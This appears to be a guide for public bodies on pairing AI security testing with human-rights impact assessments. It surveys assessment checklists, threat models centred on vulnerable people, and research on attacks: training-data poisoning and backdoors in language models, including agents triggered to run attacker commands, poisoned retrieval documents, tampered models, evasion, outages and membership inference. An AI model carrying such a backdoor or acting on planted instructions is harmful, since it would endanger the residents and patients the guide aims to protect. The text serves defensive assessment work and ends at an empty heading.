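COBRA covers most of the scoping and has four steps. In the first, preliminary scoping, the team records the system's purpose, components, setting and data, the degree of human intervention, the people it may affect, and who is responsible for what. This record can also serve as the system's entry in the organisation's list. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire mainly for officials who buy AI, usefully adds the pre-trained models and software packages on which the system depends. Some Dutch public bodies will already have part of the list in the Netherlands'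 public Algorithm Register. Registration is voluntary, but ECNL reports that the government intends to make it compulsory for algorithms with a significant impact.

In the second step, the team looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm but not necessarily causes of it. The Model groups them by whether they arise in the system's field of application, its design and development, or its deployment.

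In the third step, the team maps potential impacts. It considers whether the system operates close to decisions or actions that affect people, selects the relevant areas from a list of 17 (such as privacy or the administration of justice), and describes how the harm would differ between groups. It also makes a first estimate of severity and probability. In the fourth step, triage, the team decides how much further work the system needs.

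### A short questionnaire

The lists in the Model are too long for a town to work through for every piece of software. It could adapt a few of the questions for a first screening:

| Question | Housing chatbot | Benefit-claim flagging | Printer-paper forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it make or substantially inform decisions about people? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it process personal data? | Yes | Yes | No |
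| Could it affect children or people in vulnerable situations? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would anyone gain by breaching, corrupting or misusing it? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Could an attack cause harm that nobody can reverse? | Yes | Yes | No |

The Council of Europe does not set a threshold for escalation, so the town has to choose one. Simply adding up the answers could hide a grave harm to a few people. To illustrate a system that affects few people, the Model uses a charity's chatbot that tells survivors of domestic violence about their rights and available shelters. Its example of short-term effects is a municipal housing office's chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction. Each example illustrates only one factor, not the overall risk, but a scoring system that averaged the factors could easily rank both chatbots among the lowest risks.

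The Methodology partly guards against this by suggesting that any formula should account for grave harms that affect few people. A safer rule for the town is to escalate a system if any single answer points to grave or irreversible harm. This will send some harmless systems to the next stage, but that stage costs much less than a full test.

One expert whom FRA interviewed uses another shortcut. The expert's organisation has a questionnaire on 50 fundamental rights, but first asks what the system does and in what context, so that it can leave out irrelevant rights. Systems outside the high-risk category can still discriminate or limit people's autonomy, so the organisation also offers a lighter assessment for them.

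### Zero questions and triage

For an escalated system, the team should consider whether the organisation needs it at all before anyone studies its defences. The Council of Europe provides six "zero questions" for this:

- Is AI appropriate for the problem, or would existing tools and processes solve it with less risk?
- How well will the system meet the deployer's needs and expectations?
- How fairly will its effects fall across the groups it touches?
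- Are the available data good and representative enough for it to be effective and safe?
- Does the organisation have the people and resources to reduce the risks?
- In what settings might people use the system, and how could they misuse or abuse it?

Answering the first question can resolve a security problem without any testing. If residents only need the phone numbers of shelters, the town could put them on a web page, which would have no chats to leak. The fifth question will be awkward for small organisations, because a town that cannot afford to monitor the chatbot or repair it after an attack has a reason not to launch it.

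Triage can end in three ways. The team can stop because the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or because any effects would be insignificant. It can also stop because it finds the system incompatible with human rights, in which case the organisation should not build or use it. If the team finds serious potential impacts, it may consult stakeholders and carry out the full assessment.

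The likelihood of an attack can change quickly, so the town should not stop because an effect seems unlikely unless the harm would also be minor.

### Question B.4.1

The Model deals with attackers most directly in question B.4.1, which has three parts:

1. What motivations and opportunities does the system give malicious actors to breach, corrupt or misuse it?
2. What risks would attempts to compromise its safety, security and robustness create, for example through adversarial attacks, data poisoning, model inversion or data breaches?
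3. What would such exploitation mean for the human rights of the people affected, for democracy or for the rule of law?

The Council of Europe lists financial gain, political objectives and "other perceived benefits" as possible motives for attacking an AI system. It warns that attackers could use a system to facilitate human rights abuses, undermine trust or harm people.

For the housing chatbot, the first part might describe a violent former partner who wants to find a resident and can type questions into a public page. The second part would cover ways to make the chatbot reveal another resident's chat. In the third, the team would write that the former partner could find and attack the resident, which threatens her life and physical safety as well as her privacy. An engineer could answer the second part without help, but the other two need someone who knows the residents.

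The question is valuable because it keeps the attacker, the weakness and the victim together. But it is very brief, and the Council of Europe gives no worked example or method for getting from the second part to the third. A team in a hurry could write "data breach" and "privacy" and move on.

Two other questions in the Model can help with uses that don't involve hacking. Question C.6.1 covers the effects of malfunction, misuse and malicious application on people's rights. Question B.6.7 covers repurposing. Its example is a face recognition system for confirming people's identity that someone then uses to identify petty criminals at a concert venue in real time. In a case like this, the organisation that owns the system may be the source of the danger.

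### What other checklists cover

The European Commission's expert group took a narrower approach to security in its well-known questionnaire. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is the final version of the questions that came with its 2019 guidelines, which it revised after a trial that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The section on resilience to attack has six main questions. The first is whether faults, attacks or misuse could have damaging effects, "e.g. to human or societal safety". The other five are about protection:

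- whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate or meets a security standard
- how exposed it is to attacks, and which ones the developer considered
- what measures protect it over its lifecycle
- whether anyone has tested it by attacking it
- whether users know how long they will receive security updates.

A developer could answer all five well without naming anyone an attack would hurt. The wording of one item makes this more likely, because the group describes model inversion as inferring the model's parameters, which are the company's property. Security researchers more often use the term for reconstructing training data, which may describe real people.

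The High-Level Expert Group on AI did intend organisations to consider people first, stating that they should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the list. It suggests questions for that assessment about discrimination, children, personal data and freedom of expression. Only the personal data questions mention security measures, so a team could complete both the assessment and the list without considering, for example, whether an attack could lead to discrimination.

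UNESCO covers the two subjects in one chapter, one after the other. The chapter's first six questions cover measures against manipulation and data poisoning, protection of the data in use, ways of noticing an attack, and testing before and after launch. In the table that follows, the team describes each negative impact, its gravity from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic", the people or groups it would affect, how long it would last, how far it could be remedied and how likely it is. The team must also state which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately.

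The table is well suited to linking weaknesses in a system to the people they could harm, but its sample entry for a negative impact, "there is no way to detect data poisoning", describes only the weakness. An official who copied it would rate the gravity of a technical flaw without saying whom it harms. A more useful entry would be that someone could alter the data unnoticed and cause the system to refuse housing to eligible families.

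*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC as ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on how AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. It has clauses on directly affected parties, benefits and harms, system failures, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. No heading in the final draft mentions security. Attacks fit most naturally under misuse, but when a team without a security specialist considers misuse, it may think first of careless users.

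The guide by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights also starts from the people a system could affect, because it covers the rights assessment that Article 27 of the AI Act requires. The two organisations warn against reducing the assessment to a checklist and want it to inform the decision to deploy a system instead of justifying that decision afterwards. This timing is essential for a security review, because a threat the town discovers after signing the contract may be expensive to remove.

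| Tool | Whether the system is protected | Who would be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, question B.4.1 | Motives, openings and kinds of attack | Effects on people's rights, in the same question |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, ALTAI | Five of the six security questions | The first security question, in general terms, and a separate rights assessment |
| UNESCO | Six questions on measures and testing | A table on gravity, reach, remedy and likelihood |
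| ISO/IEC 42005 | No separate heading in the final draft | Affected parties, harms and foreseeable misuse |
| ECNL and the Danish Institute | Not the main subject | The starting point |

### Threat models that start from people

The team first needs to identify the people an attack could harm, who include more than the system's users. In the asylum systems that FRA studied, the users are officials, but applicants have the most at stake. Two deployers of a tool that searches for information about applicants' countries of origin said that applicants do not learn that officials use it. Those applicants would not know to complain if someone had tampered with the tool.

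Another of the asylum systems analyses dialect. An expert told FRA that if such a system fails to recognise an applicant's dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. A government that wanted its exiles sent home would therefore have a motive to corrupt the system, and the victims would be people who had never used it. The housing chatbot can also harm people who never used it, such as a resident's children or the friend who is sheltering her.

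BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) can help a team find people at particular risk. BSR, which carries out human rights assessments for companies, identifies vulnerable groups by four kinds of disadvantage: discrimination in law, discrimination in society, practical circumstances such as poverty or disability, and the need to stay hidden. Hidden groups are easy to miss because they may not speak up for their rights. For each group, the team can consider who would want to harm or control its members, what access these potential attackers already have, and what the system would add.

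The attacker in the resulting threat model may look very different from the usual one:

| | Starting from the system | Starting from a resident in hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An unknown outsider | A former partner |
| Motive | Money or publicity | Finding her |
| Access | The public chat page | The same page, and perhaps an old phone still logged in to her account |
| Knowledge | How language models work | Her date of birth, her children's names, how she writes |
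| Target | The whole database | One address |
| Success | Thousands of records | One correct answer |

The former partner is a weak attacker if measured by his knowledge of the model, as in the OECD's questions about access, but he may know enough about the resident to answer her security questions. An alarm triggered by bulk downloads would not detect him. A low number of successful attempts would also offer little reassurance, because he needs to succeed only once.

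Employers pose a different problem because they may already have permission to use the system. Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot for confidential advice about health and harassment, and a manager with an administrator's account reads the chats to find out who is planning to complain. Article 15 of the AI Act concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties, so a threat model based on its wording could omit the manager, who did not have to break in. The company may also be paying for the evaluation, so the evaluator has to be free to list the client as a threat.

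A state may not need to hack a system if it can legally order the provider to hand over data. Encryption does not prevent this if the provider holds the key, but storing less data limits what the provider can hand over. If a system serves journalists, asylum seekers or a persecuted minority, the threat model should cover both the state where they live and any state they have fled.

BSR also recommends tracing how a harm to one right can lead to a harm to another. In its example, a chatbot reveals a person's private data, someone publishes the data to expose them, and someone else then physically attacks them. A team that examines only the leak will record a privacy problem and miss the danger to the person's life.

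The town can now describe the threat in one sentence: a former partner who knows the names of a resident and her children questions the chatbot until it reveals where she is staying. From this, a tester knows what role to play and what counts as success, and managers know what the test is for.

### Consulting people without exposing them

The team will have to guess at much of this unless it talks to people who know the danger. The Council of Europe recommends considering the views of people who are disproportionately at risk, who are particularly vulnerable to harm, or who have little influence over the system's design. It also suggests that team members reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. Someone who has never had to hide an address may not realise that an attacker can find it from the name of a child's school.

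Consultation can endanger the people consulted. A partner could read an emailed invitation to a meeting for survivors of domestic violence, and a list of participants would be a target for theft. The Methodology mentions the difficulty of reaching isolated groups but offers little practical help with keeping them safe. As of February 2026, the Council of Europe had not yet developed its detailed resources on engagement, which it planned for later that year.

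BSR accepts consultation with representatives, such as independent experts and human rights defenders, as well as with affected people. The town could start with staff at a local shelter, who know how violent partners find people and can describe this without naming anyone. If residents also want to take part, the shelter can contact them in a way it knows is safe. The town should not need their names, and it should keep the notes out of the chatbot and any other system it is evaluating. Representatives may know little about people who have never sought help, so the threat model should record that gap.

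The conversation should be about harm and doesn't need technical detail. The team might ask what a violent partner would want to know, which small facts would reveal the resident's address, and what the resident would need if it leaked. The team can ask these questions without disclosing a flaw it has found but not yet repaired.

The FRA study's approach to anonymity is a useful model for writing up the results. Its interviewers promised anonymity, and the agency described systems vaguely enough that readers could not identify unusual ones. The agency acknowledges that this limited what it could publish. With a small group of residents, the town would have to be at least as careful, because an unusual story can identify someone even without a name.

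Publication creates a similar conflict. UNESCO encourages governments to publish their completed assessments, and the Council of Europe recommends communicating findings publicly where appropriate. According to FRA, the AI Act also requires a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment to be entered in a public EU database, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Companies disclose much less. BSR noted in February 2025 that it and others had carried out many standalone human rights assessments of AI for companies, none of which had been published in full.

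The town can publish one document and restrict another. The public document would name the groups at risk, the harms the town considered, the kinds of protection in place and how to complain. The restricted document would contain the working attack, the affected component and the test records. Once the supplier has repaired a flaw, the town can publish more. Secrecy should protect residents from attackers, so if the town accepts a flaw instead of having it repaired, residents need to know at least enough to avoid the danger.

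### One assessment or two

The remaining choice is whether to combine the security evaluation and the rights assessment. Combining them saves work because both need the same description of the system and of the people an attack could harm. It also requires engineers and rights specialists to discuss a finding before either group closes it. A small town may have to combine them because it might have only one official to do both. BSR supports building human rights into existing work, including red teaming, audits and data quality reviews.

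One argument for separate assessments is that they require different expertise. BSR acknowledges that human rights assessments are more qualitative than quantitative and do not replace technical ones. The Council of Europe allows cybersecurity assessments and certificates as supporting evidence for a HUDERIA analysis, but states that they "do not replace or merge with it". Separate documents also make it easier to consult residents about one while keeping the other confidential.

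The FRA interviews can support either view. Organisations already assess technical and data protection risks, so adding rights to those assessments may be the quickest way to get any rights analysis done. But a combined assessment could still focus mostly on technical and data protection risks, because a test score is easier to report than a resident's fear of being found. This danger seems greater for systems that could cause grave harm, because a combined form can look complete even if the part about people is nearly empty.

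For those systems, it is better to run separate security and rights assessments that use the same system description, map of affected people and threat model. One short form is enough for the printer-paper forecast. When the assessments are separate, the two teams would meet whenever a test produced a finding. The security team would explain what an attacker could do, and the rights team would add who would be harmed and how. ISO/IEC's final draft includes an annex on aligning an AI impact assessment with other assessments, which could help the teams divide the work.

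## Attacks that corrupt a system's decisions or shut it down

Suppose someone wants the town's benefit-flagging system to unfairly flag families from one neighbourhood. They could tamper with the past cases it learns from, a component the supplier built into it, or one family's file. They could also shut the system down in the week the town pays benefits. Tampering damages the integrity of the system's decisions, and a shutdown makes the system unavailable.

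| Attack | What the attacker changes | Access the attacker needs | Example of harm | Rights at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of training data | Examples the model learns from | A way to publish text that developers collect, or to edit or label records | A model that reads X-rays misses pneumonia in women | Life, health, non-discrimination |
| Poisoning of retrieved documents | Files the system looks up during use | A way to add a document | An assistant gives claimants the wrong deadline | Social security |
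| Model poisoning | A finished model or component | A place in the supply chain, or an account on a model-sharing site | Courts in several regions use a tool that overstates one group's risk of reoffending | Liberty, fair trial, non-discrimination |
| Evasion | A single input | A way to submit or alter that input | A face recognition system matches an innocent person to a suspect | Liberty, privacy |
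| Availability attack | Whether the service works | Often only an internet connection | An emergency line cannot sort its calls | Life, health |

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Large language models are exposed to this because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

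Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption on 72 models trained from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Their training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

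The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

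A supplier's assurance that 99.9% of its data is clean is therefore weak evidence that the system is secure. An assessor will learn more by asking who could have added a few hundred malicious documents to the data.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is simple to teach, and a user would notice it at once, unlike a subtly wrong decision about a benefit claim. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The near-constant number may also not hold generally, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

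An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text planted in website comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. About 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a comment on a random page reaches the training data:

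0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 through, which is feasible with automated posting. But the team used only one set of filters and simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, which may block bots. It also warns that languages with little available text may be more vulnerable, because an attacker can saturate that text more easily. Speakers of those languages would then get the least reliable answers about their health or legal rights.

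Researchers disagree on whether the effects of poisoned training data survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over another, using training text of which 0.1% was poisoned. The poisoned text raised the preference by 19 percentage points in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

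*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were more vulnerable. The study trained models to act as agents that run commands on a user's computer, again with 0.1% poison in the original training text and clean data afterwards. When the trigger was a type of file name that could appear in an ordinary request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

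The 92.7% should be read with caution because a request counted as a success if any one of 32 tries produced the command. With a rarer trigger, the figure for the largest model was 10.5%. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, it fell to 1.4%. A few hundred documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but there is no evidence yet that so few can make a finished agent reliably carry out a harmful action.

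An agent that runs an attacker's commands could delete a claimant's file or change the bank account that receives their payments. Which rights are at risk depends on what the organisation lets the agent do, so the assessor needs a list of those permissions as well as the test results.

### Poisoned medical knowledge

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* on poisoning that needs no trigger. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, and even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the hospital behind the study, puts the amount at as little as 0.001% of the training data. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

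The most popular open-source benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare medical models, did not detect the poisoned models. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark score could therefore buy a poisoned one. The team also built a fact-checker that compares a model's output with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content.

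Babatunde Carew, who reviewed the study for clinicians, considers its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. The study was also a simulation, so it does not show that any patient has received poisoned advice. Such advice would put the rights to life and health at risk, especially for people who have no doctor to check it with.

### Poisoned documents in a live system

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from a collection of documents, such as a council's benefit rules. The system searches the collection for passages relevant to each question, and the model writes an answer from them. An attacker who can add to the collection can corrupt these answers without changing the model or its training data. The planted text can simply state something false, whereas prompt injection plants instructions for the model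 to follow.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that plants one document per question, using 300 questions drawn equally from three public sets. Across four models, the system gave the attacker's answer 61% to 91% of the time. The attacker had to know the question in advance and be able to add a document, but did not need to know anything about the model.

Real systems may be harder to fool, because the team used small models, tested no defences, and searched much smaller collections than a real system might. For one set of questions, it used fewer than 130 genuine passages from an original collection of 2.7 million, so the planted documents had little competition. However, some real systems may also search small collections, such as a town's benefit rules, which might fill only a few hundred pages.

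If someone planted a false deadline in those rules, families could miss their chance to claim money they are entitled to. Once staff find the document, they can delete it, which is far easier than retraining a model. They would still need a record of who received the false answer, because deleting the document doesn't help families who have already missed the real deadline.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked medical AI assistants that look up similar scans and their reports. Without knowing what doctors would ask, they poisoned less than 1% of the entries with plausible but misleading reports. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell from an average of 89.6% with a clean database to 77.9% with a poisoned one. It scored 67.4% with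 no database, so the attack removed about half the benefit of having one. On a second set, where the model already did badly, accuracy fell by only about one point.

### Attacks aimed at one group

An attacker who wants to harm a particular group has a reason to leave everyone else's results alone, since a general decline would attract attention. If other results don't change, overall accuracy falls by the group's drop in accuracy multiplied by its share of cases. For example, if a group makes up 4% of patients and the model's accuracy for them drops from 90% to 65%, overall accuracy drops by one percentage point. A hospital could easily mistake that for normal variation between two versions of a model.

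Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this on a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 26,684 images and attacked 17 groups in turn, defined by sex, age or both. In each experiment, they relabelled some or all of the target group's pneumonia images in the training data as clear. The model then missed more pneumonia in that group, while its overall performance held up. Among the age groups, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable.

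The bias also appeared when the team tested the models on two larger collections of X-rays from elsewhere, except for the bias against under-20s, because those collections contained no children. A hospital that used them to check a model poisoned to target under-20s would have found nothing wrong and could then have used the model on children.

The claim that overall performance holds up is most plausible when the targeted group is small. If a model starts missing many more cases in a large group, such as women, the overall rate of missed cases should eventually rise, and a hospital tracking that rate might notice. The attack was also imprecise at times. For example, targeting patients aged 60 to 80 also harmed those aged 40 to 60.

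The method dates back at least to *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). In one experiment, on a standard dataset of adults, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In another, on photographs of faces, accuracy for one subgroup of Latino and Middle Eastern people fell from 100% to 60%, although the model received only pixels and no information about anyone's ethnicity. Removing ethnicity from a dataset therefore does not prevent this kind of attack, and it makes the damage harder to find because nobody can compare accuracy between groups.

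The experiment closest to the rights to liberty and a fair trial is in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025). It used data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, along with German credit records and a survey on drug use. *Adversarial Bias* measured unfairness partly as the gap between the shares of men and women who received favourable predictions. An attack with as many poisoned records as genuine ones widened that gap by 77 percentage points in one type of model trained on the COMPAS data.

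However, that model's accuracy fell by 28 points, which a court could hardly overlook. In another type of model, accuracy fell by only about 4 points, but the gap widened by just 11. The experiment is good evidence that poisoning can make a model discriminate, though only weak evidence that it can do so on a large scale unnoticed.

An assessor cannot rule out an attack of this kind from an average score, and so needs results for each group in the threat model. Some groups will be too small to measure reliably, which is why Kulkarni and colleagues had to leave out patients over 80.

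### Tampered models and the supply chain

Model poisoning may require only a small change to a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights (its learned parameters) was enough to plant false biomedical facts, which the researchers checked with a set of 1,025. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. An attacker would need access to edit the model, but anyone can download an open model, edit it and offer it to others.

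Few organisations train their own models, so one tampered component can reach many of them. The town's chatbot might run on a model that a software firm adapted from a free download, and a hundred other councils might use the same firm. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an attack on one supplier of medical models affects 50 to 200 institutions. They based the scenario on earlier research, not a real incident, and have only medium confidence in it.

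Attackers have already used part of this route. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries cites research showing that people still upload malicious model files to popular sharing platforms, whose security checks miss them. In February 2025, for example, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, the best-known of these platforms. The company thought they looked more like a trial of the technique than a full campaign.

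Those files were dangerous because they contained hidden code that runs when someone opens the model. The code can give an attacker access to the organisation's computers, including any personal data on them, but it does not by itself change the model's decisions. Such cases show that tampered models can get past a platform's checks, but not that anyone has spread a model with a hidden bias against a group of people.

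Organisations that train a model together face a related threat. Several hospitals, for example, might each send updates to a shared model to avoid pooling their patients' records. *Fairis* (2026) describes two earlier attacks in which a dishonest participant sends updates that make the model unfair. One kept overall accuracy steady, and the other increased the disparity between groups by up to 90%. Since no hospital can see the others' records, the honest ones may struggle to find the source of the bias.

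A deployer can use a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to check that a model file matches the one the supplier published. This check cannot reveal changes made before publication, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes for data, so the deployer also needs to know where the supplier got the model and who could have altered it. If a component turns out to be corrupt, the supplier needs a list of its customers, and each customer needs to know which decisions the component influenced. A defendant cannot challenge a risk score effectively if nobody can say which version of the model produced it.

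### Crafted inputs

An evasion attack can use a photograph with small, calculated changes. A person may not notice them, because the model relies on numerical patterns that people do not use. The attacker does not need access to the training data, but does need a way to submit an input or alter someone else's. To alter a hospital scan, for example, the attacker might need to get into the system that stores or processes the images.

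Yang and colleagues used this technique in their attack on medical assistants. They altered each planted scan so that the search software would treat it as similar to many patients' scans, changing no pixel by more than about 6% of its full range. They targeted the search, not a diagnosis, but the experiment shows how little an attacker may need to change a medical image to mislead software.

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that exploits demographic bias already present in a model. The attacker acts while the system is in use and needs neither the training data nor the model's weights, so defences designed to detect tampering during training do not cover this attack. A model that works less well for some groups may therefore also be easier to attack in ways that harm those groups, so bias audit results belong in the security evaluation.

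In face recognition and document checks, the attacker may be the person in front of the camera. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training text, gives the example of a state that attacks a border control system so that its agents can cross freely. The threat model should also cover attacks in which someone alters a photograph so that the system matches a dissident or an asylum seeker to a wanted criminal. The victim could be detained because of an image they have never seen. Letting officers override the match reduces that danger only if they have the time and authority to do so.

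The clearest examples outside the laboratory involve security software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes attackers who craft inputs to get past spam filters and intrusion detectors, often changing their methods when defenders add new rules. Spammers can try thousands of messages and see which ones arrive, whereas someone trying to fool a border camera gets far fewer chances and could be arrested after a failed attempt.

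### Why known cases are rare

The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed that hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data, and that other research from 2025 found several victim organisations. The Centre does not name the organisations or say whether anyone lost care, money or liberty as a result, so it is hard for an assessor to estimate how likely such an attack is.

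One explanation for the lack of detail is that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants to stop a family's benefits could bribe a caseworker or steal a password without understanding machine learning.

The other explanation is that victims do not recognise an attack when it happens. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a radiology model that starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups after an insider adds about 250 poisoned images. The errors look like existing health care inequalities, so nobody suspects an attack until a study of patient outcomes years later. The team estimates that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, though this estimate also comes from modelled scenarios.

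Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law can delay detection, because it may limit comparisons between patients and between hospitals. The same law protects those patients' records from being shared. A hospital can ease this conflict by comparing groups' error rates internally and sharing only the totals, although totals for very small groups can still identify people.

Both explanations are probably partly true, and nobody has the data to say which matters more. An assessor should therefore record the likelihood of poisoning as unknown, rather than infer from the few public cases that it is low, and should rely mainly on severity.

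### Outages

A system that has stopped working is easier to notice than a poisoned model. An attacker with no knowledge of AI can shut a system down by flooding it with requests, locking its files and demanding a ransom, or disabling a supplier it depends on. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* notes that ransomware attacks on public bodies have become common and can prevent them from doing their jobs.

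In June 2024, criminals used ransomware against non-AI systems at Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the contributing factors. An outage of an AI system that reads scans or sorts emergency calls could harm patients in the same way if the hospital had no other way to do the work in time.

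The harm from an outage depends on how long people can manage without the service. A caller with chest pains may have minutes. A family waiting for a benefit payment may have a few days before it runs out of food or misses the rent, and someone who wants to renew a library card can wait for weeks. For each group in the threat model, the assessor can record how soon an outage would start to harm them and compare that with the time the organisation needs to restore or replace the service.

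When an attack shuts down an AI system, staff often have to take over its work. A benefits office that can still pay claims by hand might get through a two-day outage with little harm. If it has dismissed the people who knew how to do that, the same attack could leave families without money, which affects their right to social security. An organisation that plans to cut staff after introducing an AI system should therefore reassess the effect of an outage before making the cuts.

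Poisoning can also cause a partial outage, which is much harder to see. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker could make a model respond with nonsense to certain phrases, leaving users without useful answers on those topics. If the phrase were the name of a minority language or of an illness such as HIV, only the people who typed it would lose the service. Monitoring would show the system running normally, and the organisation would learn of the problem only if those people had another way to complain.

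## Attacks that expose personal data or turn an assistant against its user

An attacker who wants information has good reason to leave a system working. If the firm behind the town's housing chatbot fine-tunes the next version on residents' old chats, the model's parameters may retain some of what residents wrote, even after the firm deletes the chat database. Anyone who can question the model can then try to extract it. An attacker can also trick the assistant into revealing whatever it can read at that moment, or bypass the AI and steal a password.

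### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. The attack works because a model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in it. Some sentences are easy for any model to predict, so the attacker has to judge whether the target model predicts the record better than it would have without training on it.

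The most powerful membership inference attacks use reference models. The attacker trains many similar models, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training more than 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters. A blind guess at which of two texts came from the training data, when only one did, is right 50% of the time. The attack's success rate stayed just under 70% on models trained in the usual way, with each text used once. On one small model, it rose from 62% to 74% when the team halved the training data and used every text twice.

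Fine-tuned models are much more exposed, since developers often train them on a small set of texts several times. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with the public version it came from, looking only at the words the fine-tuned model still predicted incorrectly. If fine-tuning had made the correct words more probable, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data.

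When set to wrongly flag 1% of outside texts, the attack caught 99.0% of the news texts used to fine-tune Llama-2, an open model from Meta. It caught only 17.6% when the team used LoRA, a method that reduces computation by training only a small set of added parameters. For the much smaller GPT-2, the attack caught 82.6% without LoRA and 1.5% with it. A town could therefore learn more about this risk by asking its supplier which method it used. But the attacker needs to see the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which some services hide.

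### When being in the data is the secret

Confirming that a model was trained on a particular record can harm someone when all the training data comes from a narrow group, because it reveals that the person belongs to that group. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model only on messages from people with HIV. An employer who has one harmless message from an employee, asking to move an appointment, could test whether the model was trained on it and learn the diagnosis. If an aid agency trained a model on interviews from a single refugee camp, a government that had intercepted one person's account of her journey could confirm that she had been there. Confirming that a model was trained on a particular page from the public web will harm hardly anyone.

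Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) note in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that knowing a patient's record was in the training data can also reveal where the patient received care. They tested a model trained on hospital records and found no statistically significant difference between records in the training data and records outside it in 10,000 samples, even when they gave the model long stretches of each record. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports strong membership signals in models fine-tuned on clinical notes, so the earlier result does not show that medical models in general are safe from this attack.

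As with poisoning, an average can hide the patients at most risk. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend separate checks for people with rare diagnoses and for those over 85, who made up about 5% of the data set. If the model leaks one of their records, an attacker can more easily work out whose it is.

Before any test, an assessor can write down what a person's presence alone in the data would reveal. This analysis should include the public description of the data, because an attacker learns little from a match without knowing that the messages came from an HIV clinic. Developers are under pressure to describe their training data openly, but for a data set like this one they may need to leave out the name of the clinic or the camp.

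### Model inversion

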